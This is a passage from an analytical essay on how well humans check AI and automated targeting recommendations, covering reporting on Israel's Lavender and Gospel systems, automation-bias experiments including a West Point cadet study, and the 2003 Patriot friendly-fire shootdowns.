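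Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. He reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that the military describes how the process is meant to work, while the officers describe how it worked in the first weeks. That is plausible, but it leaves one direct contradiction unresolved. The officers say the army had waived the requirement to check, and the military says its rules require an independent examination. The orders from October 2023 would help settle this, as would any computer records of when officers opened and approved each entry.

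A later Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the target center around the clock. The 20-second figure therefore can't represent all the vetting that took place.

But the investigation also supports part of the original story. Two people said that before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. A third said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. One person thought it reasonable to halve the work in wartime, but added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." These sources are anonymous too, because describing military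 technology without permission is a crime in Israel.

CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film *NAZA* draws on conversations with 24 Israeli military or intelligence whistleblowers, and that the army rejects their testimony. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents the reply that the military uses AI to assess and reduce harm to civilians.

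Elliott also tries to estimate how long lawyers had for each target. The Israeli air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which he considers generous. By the formula above, each would have had about 17 minutes per target. Elliott finds it implausible that so few people could keep reviewing targets diligently at that pace, amid national trauma and fury.

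In a reply to the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review. Cox, who had done thousands of these reviews, called legal review of every file a best practice that isn't always feasible, especially in large-scale combat. He also wrote that concerns he raised had several times prevented a mistake that would have killed or injured civilians. Cox is right that Elliott's figure doesn't prove the review was careless, especially since the military had probably validated some of the targets before the war. But his experience is also a reason to worry when an armed force reviews fewer files or hurries through them.

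### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of these systems reply that automating the drudgery leaves people more time for judgment. The Israeli military makes this argument in its statement, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

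Suppose Cukor's rough figure were exact, software did all the gathering, and the same staff spent the whole day on analysis. Each target would get 33 times as much analysis as before if the number of targets stayed the same, and more than three times as much if the number rose tenfold. CSIS also cites an official who credits language models with a further fivefold increase in speed. If that raised the increase in targets from tenfold to fiftyfold, each would get only two-thirds of the analysis it had before.

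The break-even point is therefore a 33-fold rise in targets per person. The 18th Airborne Corps matched the old cell's output with a hundredth of the staff, which is a hundredfold rise. If the old cell's 2,000 people had spent 3% of their time on analysis, that would equal 60 people analyzing full-time, three times as many as the whole new cell. Cukor wasn't describing the 2003 cell, and many of its members probably never analyzed anything, so this is only a check on whether reviewers could end up with more time per target. On these numbers they would have less, because the staff cuts were so deep.

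The quality of a review also depends on how quickly the analyst can take in the evidence. An analyst who once walked between terminals collecting printouts can now see the same sources on one map, and may learn more in 14 minutes than they used to in an hour. That would mean a smaller τ in the sensitivity formula. This is the best argument for Maven as an aid to review, and a seeded test at working speed could check it.

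Whether reviewers get the saved time depends mostly on what limits the number of strikes. If a force is short of aircraft or missiles, more approved targets are of little use, and its staff can look longer at the ones they have. If it is short of targets, it can use the saved time to produce more. According to the NZ Herald, the Israeli military ran low on prepared targets in late 2023 and used the Gospel to keep up the pace of bombing. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the intelligence unit behind these tools, had written before the war of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. A commander who sees reviewers as a bottleneck is unlikely to give them extra time. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the speed made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

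Software can run some checks without taking the reviewer's time. With Palantir's tools, commanders choose how many checks for possible civilian harm to run, how far around the target to search and which data to use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Such checks can keep pace with any number of targets, but their accuracy depends on the data, and the official no-strike list can be out of date.

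A fixed minimum of evidence, such as two independent sources for each target, protects the reviewer's time more directly, because the force then can't approve targets faster than its staff can meet the minimum. This works only if the force keeps to the minimum when demand for targets is highest. Israel had such a rule for Lavender and relaxed it at the start of the war.

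## Trust: relying on the machine too much or too little

Even with plenty of time, reviewers still have to decide which recommendations to question, and their choice depends largely on how much they trust the software. Reviewers who trust it too much approve wrong targets, while those who trust it too little reject correct ones or redo work the software had already done well.

### Matching trust to reliability

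Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. John Lee and Katrina See, whose account of trust in automation is widely used, point out that a person's trust should match the system's average reliability and also rise and fall with its performance on different tasks and at different times.

Suppose the software recommends 900 vehicles, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 buildings, of which 30% are wrong. Overall, it is right 92.5% of the time. A reviewer has time for 100 thorough checks, each of which would expose any error. A reviewer who knows only the overall figure and picks cases at random will find, on average, 7 or 8 of the 75 errors, while one who knows the software is weak on buildings and checks all of them will find 30. The early Maven models did much worse in unfamiliar terrain than elsewhere, so a single accuracy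 figure for the whole system would not have shown users where to concentrate their checks.

Researchers call relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". They call it "abuse" when designers and managers automate part of a job without considering how well people can do the rest. One example of misuse is the US Army's Patriot crews in 2003, whom the Army itself described as "100% reliant" on the system, as quoted by Cummings and colleagues.

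Algorithm aversion is a form of disuse in which people reject a machine's advice when following it would have been better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. In 1988 the crew shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what the paper describes as a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system.

Disuse often begins with false alarms. Suppose a program warns of protected buildings near a target. It gives a warning for 90% of the targets that have one nearby and, by mistake, for 10% of those that don't. If 10 targets in 1,000 are near a protected building, the program will give 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. The program is fairly accurate, but most of its warnings are false because so few targets are near protected buildings. Staff who find that eleven warnings in twelve are false may start dismissing all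 of them.

### Following wrong advice, and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a flour warehouse because the software labeled it a missile store. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a reviewer may not check whether there is a school next to the warehouse if the software shows no warning about one.

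Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, pressed one button when a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

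Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. A student could therefore have caught all its mistakes by looking at another part of the screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
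| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for those working without it. They resisted only 35% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. But they did better overall, because the aid was usually right and helped them with events they would otherwise have missed.

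The same data can support adopting an aid and show that its users are a poor check on it. A commander who compared the two groups' total scores would correctly conclude that the aid was worth having. But a reviewer's job is to catch the software's errors, and the students with the aid did far worse on the cases it got wrong.

The students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed it was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions. They still relied on it when the gauges contradicted it. An armed force that asks its reviewers how much they trust the software could therefore get skeptical answers from people who approve nearly everything. Students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but a correlation among 39 people is weak evidence about the cause.

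Later experiments suggest that people follow wrong advice in three ways. Some never look at the evidence that contradicts it, some see the evidence but discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. A rule that reviewers must open the target folder before approving would help only reviewers who would otherwise not look at the evidence.

The simulation differs from target review in that the students had seconds to respond and the joystick took up most of their attention. But they also had instruments they knew to be correct, an advantage target reviewers rarely have.

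### Why a more reliable machine can get a worse check

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how well people supervise an automated monitor whose reliability stays the same, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the procedure in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. They knew the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

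Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the software caught the same number in every block, which was 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the rest, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the people whose software varied in reliability caught more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they caught over 80%, while the other group's rate stayed low. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The people used to constant reliability improved but still didn't catch up.

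The 1993 article reports an exception. Participants whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. People with several tasks seem to shift their attention away from the one the machine appears to be handling. This is often sensible, but it suggests that a reviewer who also answers messages, briefs a commander and tracks aircraft will check the software less well than one who only reviews targets.

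In this experiment, how well people did depended on whether the software's reliability changed. People whose software always caught 14 faults did no better or worse than people whose software always caught 9, although with about six people in each of those subgroups, only a large difference would have shown up. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that more reliable automation gets worse supervision, though many people take it as evidence of that.

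Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy increases automation bias. They quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more of this bias when an aid was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. But the aids differed in both how accurate they were and how constant that accuracy was, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

There are still good reasons to expect the catch rate to fall as software improves. When errors are rarer, reviewers tend to miss a larger share of them, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers also have less incentive to check, because each check is less likely to find an error. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and exposes 60% of errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer will catch about one error for every eight hours of checking. If 0.5% are wrong, catching one will take about 83 hours. A reviewer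 who finds nothing for two weeks, with a queue waiting, may start to skip the check.

The catch rate can also fall without any change in the reviewer, if an upgrade to the software removes the errors that were easiest to catch. Suppose the software makes 50 errors, 30 obvious and 20 subtle, and the reviewer catches 27 of the obvious ones and 3 of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. An upgrade then removes 25 of the obvious errors. The reviewer, working exactly as before, now catches 4 or 5 of the 5 remaining obvious errors and 3 of the 20 subtle ones, or about 30% overall.

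In that example the upgrade still reduces the number of wrong targets that get through, from 20 to about 17. But more can get through if reviewers also pay less attention. If an upgrade cuts the errors from 50 to 40 and the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, 24 wrong targets get through instead of 20. If the upgrade cuts the errors to fewer than 20, fewer get through than before even if the reviewer catches none. A small improvement in the software can therefore do more harm than a large one, if it makes reviewers relax before the software is accurate enough to justify it.

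Regularly encountering failures might keep reviewers alert, which is one argument for planting known errors in their work. No armed force would make the software itself erratic for that purpose.

### Cadets and civilians with an AI adviser

Most participants in these older experiments were students watching gauges. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants learned to tell friendly airplanes from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practiced on five pictures with no time limit. They then had either 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the airplane were hidden.

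After most of these judgments, participants received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either thoroughly tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time.

People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people who knew a little more, then fell to 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The rates measure how willing each group was to take advice, but because a switch could be toward a right or a wrong answer, they don't show which group made the most mistakes by taking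 it.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used the five easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice against visible features.

| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
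|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are 20 and 143 cases out of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The adjusted figures are more useful because they measure how often wrong advice changed a person's answer for the worse. They are based on 870 trials with wrong advice and adjust for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance.

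The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever the advice was right and the participant didn't switch, which seems to include people who had already given the right answer. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean they turned down nearly 90% of it. More likely, in most of those cases the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a participant might keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI. The similar percentages for cadets and civilians therefore don't establish that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm.

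The automation bias rate also doesn't measure how often people miss the AI's errors, because a participant who misjudged the airplane and then saw the AI make the same mistake doesn't count as biased. In targeting, that person would still let the wrong strike go ahead. How often people catch the AI's errors depends on how many were right to begin with and stayed right.

The practice scores, which averaged 77% for cadets and 52% for civilians, allow a rough estimate. If first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, and nobody abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with, cadets would finish with the right answer in about 69% of the trials where the AI was wrong (77% minus 8%), and civilians in about 34% (52% minus 18%). Both figures are probably too high, since the practice rounds had no time limit. On this estimate, 25 points of the 35-point gap come from cadets being better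 at identifying airplanes, and 10 from their being better at resisting bad advice.

### What explains the cadets' better results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, with about 14% answering both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full civilian sample in the earlier survey. The cadets were also more cautious. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the matched civilians agreed.

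But after adjusting for the other differences, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that people who know more about AI make fewer of these errors. The result isn't conclusive, because the test was for a steady rise or fall in errors with AI background and could miss a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

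Other differences could explain some of the gap. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in between many people gained experience with AI tools that make confident mistakes. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets volunteered through a course that gave them a small amount of extra credit. Fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. A comparison between new and graduating cadets, or between cadets randomly assigned to different training, would give better evidence of what West Point teaches.

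Kahn and colleagues also point out that cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the matched civilians barely distinguished between the two descriptions. They see this as a sign of justified confidence, which it would be if the description were accurate. But in the experiment, the "thoroughly tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to its accuracy. A real reviewer who hears that the software has passed its tests could likewise trust it too much if those tests didn't cover the case on the screen.

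The study leaves out much of what makes target review difficult. It did not test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the AI had failed to report. Nobody would die if a participant answered wrong, and no commander was waiting for the answer. Each person made ten judgments in a survey that took about 12 minutes, which is too little time to develop the habits of someone who has watched a system be right for months.

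Cadets are also not yet officers. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military that used a conjoint design, in which people choose between or rate hypothetical options with different features. This design can show what sort of AI service members would trust, but not how many of the AI's mistakes they would catch.

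### What training can fix

Skitka tested training more directly in a second flight simulation with 144 students. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group also got an explanation of automation bias, which covered both kinds of error and how to avoid them.

Students who heard the explanation followed 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check. They therefore caught 57% of the wrong instructions rather than 36%. Ordering people to verify made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Ordering reviewers to check each target may therefore change little by itself, even when they have the correct information in front of them.

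No form of training reduced errors of omission. On average, students missed 1.85 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce. This may be because an instruction from the aid gives a person something to check, while a missing warning doesn't. To catch the omission, a reviewer has to keep looking for problems that the software hasn't flagged, and a short briefing didn't get the students to do that. Months of realistic practice might work better, but neither this experiment nor the West Point study tested it.

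In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The second person in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, and each may have assumed that the other was watching. Two reviewers who each caught 60% of errors independently would together catch 84%, but a target that passes several reviewers has not necessarily had several independent checks.

Another approach is to hold people responsible for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may simply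 be more prone to feel accountable. The study gives little reason to expect that naming an officer as responsible for each strike will make that officer check more.

Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage these problems because they control how they test their systems and train the people who use them. That is a real advantage, but even the students who had just heard about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so a training certificate is weak evidence of how many errors a reviewer will catch.

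Asking reviewers afterward may not reveal a skipped check either. The airline pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing readings they would have expected but that had never appeared. An officer who approved a wrong target could likewise sincerely describe a check that never took place.

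## Monitoring and crew skill: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Most of the experiments on trust and training took place in simulators. The US Army's Patriot air-defense batteries provide evidence from combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Another friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto it.

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them by flight path and other features. An officer and an assistant watch the tracks on screens in a truck-mounted control station. The battery's semi-automatic mode uses approval by consent, and its automatic mode uses approval by exception. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led a study of the human side of the shootdowns and looks back on it in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017).

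### March 23: the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

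The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the check failed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, covering missiles from around the world rather than the known threat from Iraq.

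The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The inquiry also concluded that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew had no way of knowing that, and thought it was a missile aimed at them.

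The Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. US Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### March 24: the F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and it classified the F-16 as hostile, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Central Command announced the incident on March 25, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, and some accounts mistakenly give that as the date it happened.

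Public accounts don't establish whether the Patriot would have fired, or how soon. The battery was formally under approval by exception, but an operator can't veto a launch while taking cover.

### April 2: the F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

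Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala when the Patriot software reported a ballistic missile. The crew saw a missile symbol with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their own position, according to unnamed Army sources cited in Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004). Another battery and the battalion's command center also identified a missile. Central Command found that this agreement made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

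With seconds left, an officer at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile killed White.

According to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch, but if Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. His version is more detailed, and his team read documents from the official inquiries.

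The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of an aircraft or a missile, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked. Checking might not have helped, because a false track could have shown a missile's speed. Hawley believes radar interference had created such a track, and that the interceptor, with no missile there to hit, homed in on White's aircraft instead. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes the sequence hard to reconstruct.

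Riggs's sources also describe two occasions when crews held their fire. About 100 miles south, another battery had orders to shoot at the second F/A-18, which its screen also showed as a ballistic missile. Its officers had more time, waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, which were probably friendly aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire, but its officers didn't trust the display and did not fire.

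If these accounts are right, Patriot crews could reject a wrong classification when they had time to examine it or a strong reason to doubt it.

### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defense systems did not share their tracks reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operating rules suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its crews faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 friendly aircraft flights. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

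According to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, the Army had for 12 years trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticized training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", as Hawley quotes it.

Hawley's team found that the Army had encouraged crews to trust the system without question, although earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Crew training never included those test results. False targets had also been a problem in the 1991 Gulf War. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that soldiers at first had no role in firing decisions and that units later switched to manual mode.

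Blind trust only partly explains the loss of the F/A-18. Riggs spent the weeks before the invasion with the battalion involved and repeatedly saw false missiles appear on its screens. A contractor once burst into its operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. They knew the display could be wrong but had no reliable way to tell false tracks from real ones. Riggs's sources say the track on April 2 looked unlike any false one the crew had seen.

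### What the 18% figure measures

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army considered that 18% rate of friendly engagements unacceptable. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 52%, so the same crews and equipment could easily have shot down no friendly aircraft, or several.

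The 18% is an error rate after review. To calculate the catch rate, we would also need the number of wrong tracks on which crews held fire. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If 200 of them had required a decision and crews fired on two, the catch rate would be 99%. But many appeared before the war or may never have qualified for engagement, so the true rate could be far lower.

An accurate system can produce the same 18% without effective review. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, and the crews approved every engagement it proposed. With 41,000 flights and nine real missiles, they would shoot down about two friendly aircraft and nine missiles.

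### How monitoring weakens attention and skill

Over two decades, the Army added automation to Patriot to deal with faster and more varied threats. The crew's job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the training did not change to match. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) write in *The Human Side of Automation* that after such a change, operators commonly lose skills and situational awareness, the knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what it will probably do next.

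Situational awareness depends partly on vigilance, the ability to stay alert while little happens. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant for that long. In the experiment with automated gauges, people with no other task were good at catching failures. But the gauges had a fault more than once a minute, while a Patriot crew might wait days for a real decision.

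Skill declines because a supervisor rarely has to make the judgment unaided. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) draws on the psychologist Gary Klein to explain how software can make this worse. By filtering information, software can hide the details an expert would use to decide and keep beginners from learning which details matter.

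When the software makes an unusual mistake, the operator has the authority to overrule it but no good basis for doing so. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew therefore turns a supervised system into "a de facto fully automated system".

Lack of skill and information seems to explain the two shootdowns better than inattention does. Both crews were watching their screens, and the crew that shot down the Tornado checked its IFF. But both crews had little practice in recognizing a false alarm and little outside information to help them do so.

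Hawley reconstructed the causes after the shootdowns, without a comparison group of better-trained crews. But he had warned about relying on Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Hawley says an investigator who read the paper after the war told him he had predicted everything that happened.

The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and shot one down. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

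### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, the ability to do the job when everything works normally, from adaptive expertise, the ability to handle a situation that the drills didn't cover. Adaptive expertise requires understanding how the system works and why it might be wrong.

Patriot training mostly produced routine expertise. Instructors checked whether trainees performed each task correctly, but a trainee could pass every task and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle.

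The team's main remedy was deliberate practice, in which trainees work through difficult scenarios under an expert who explains their mistakes and lets them try again. They also wanted the Army to tell crews how reliable the software was, when it tended to fail, and why. The Defense Science Board recommended including surprises in the exercises. Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that copying the events of 2003 would turn the exercises into another drill, when the next failure might look quite different.

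By one estimate, reaching basic expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years. An American officer could qualify to run a Patriot control station in about eight months, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months and a US air traffic controller 28 to 40. But the Israeli figure includes general officer training and time in a unit, and the comparison doesn't cover error rates, so it can't show how much the extra months helped.

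### Were the remedies adopted, and did they work?

The Army made some of the changes. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), it added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gave commanders their second look without the standby arrangement that failed on April 2. Instructors also began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the software's classifications.

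Hawley's team tried deliberate practice with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. He reports positive results, but gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. Afterward, units could get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method and kept moving people to new jobs before they became proficient.

Later tests suggest that the problem persisted. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents were "still all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software meant to correct the faults seen in Iraq. In tests of four successive software versions, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. In one report, DOT&E said that there was no money to fix this and that management had accepted the risk to the test assessment.

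In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. This shows that the smaller changes were not enough, but the tests can't show whether his full program would work, because the Army never adopted it.

### The cost of waiting

The Defense Science Board also judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight certain successes and one probable, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits the system with saving many lives.

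The perfect score covers only the missiles that Patriot engaged, and Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. Still, a crew that hesitated over a real missile could have caused many more deaths than the two shootdowns did. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, estimates that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, compared with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft.

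Suppose, more cautiously, that a missile that gets through kills 100 people on average and a mistaken shot kills two. A crew that has to decide immediately would save lives on average by firing whenever the chance that a track is a real missile is above about 2%. If the missile would kill only ten people, that threshold rises to about 17%. So it can be reasonable to fire at a track that is probably false.

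If a crew can wait 20 seconds and still intercept the missile, checking first is better than firing immediately. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, thought operators could have more say without much delay, according to SpaceNews. Hawley agrees that crews need more control, but not in every situation. A crew that had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed if many missiles arrived at once.

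Tight control from above can also prevent crews from firing in time. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

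### What carries over to target recommendations

There is mostly no such time pressure with fixed targets such as a warehouse, and an analyst who questions a fixed target is not in danger from it. Rejecting a correct target normally loses some military advantage but does not let a missile through within minutes. The best argument for Patriot's automatic mode is therefore weak for planned targets, though it is stronger for a mobile launcher that is about to fire.

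Another difference is that Patriot crews waited for something to happen, whereas target reviewers may have a constant queue. The reviewers are less likely to lose focus from having nothing to do, but they still have to notice rare errors among many correct recommendations.

People who review AI targeting recommendations could lose skill in nearly the same way as the Patriot crews. An analyst who used to search imagery unaided can recognize when the software has mislabeled a building, but a newcomer who has only ever confirmed labels may not be able to, however long the review lasts. Armed forces could guard against this by having analysts regularly judge images before they see the software's answer. They would also have to tell reviewers where the software has failed in tests, which the Army did not do for its Patriot crews.

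Deliberate practice may be harder to arrange for target reviewers than for Patriot crews. A Patriot simulator's designers know which tracks are friendly, so an instructor can immediately tell the crew whether they were right. The correct answer for a real target folder may remain unknown even after the strike. Training reviewers to spot errors would require past cases, including wrong targets, in which investigators had established what was actually there.

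## Interface: what the reviewer is shown, and when

The Patriot crews of 2003 were shown wrong classifications, but the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 even though their screens showed correct data. On July 3, during a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, the ship fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

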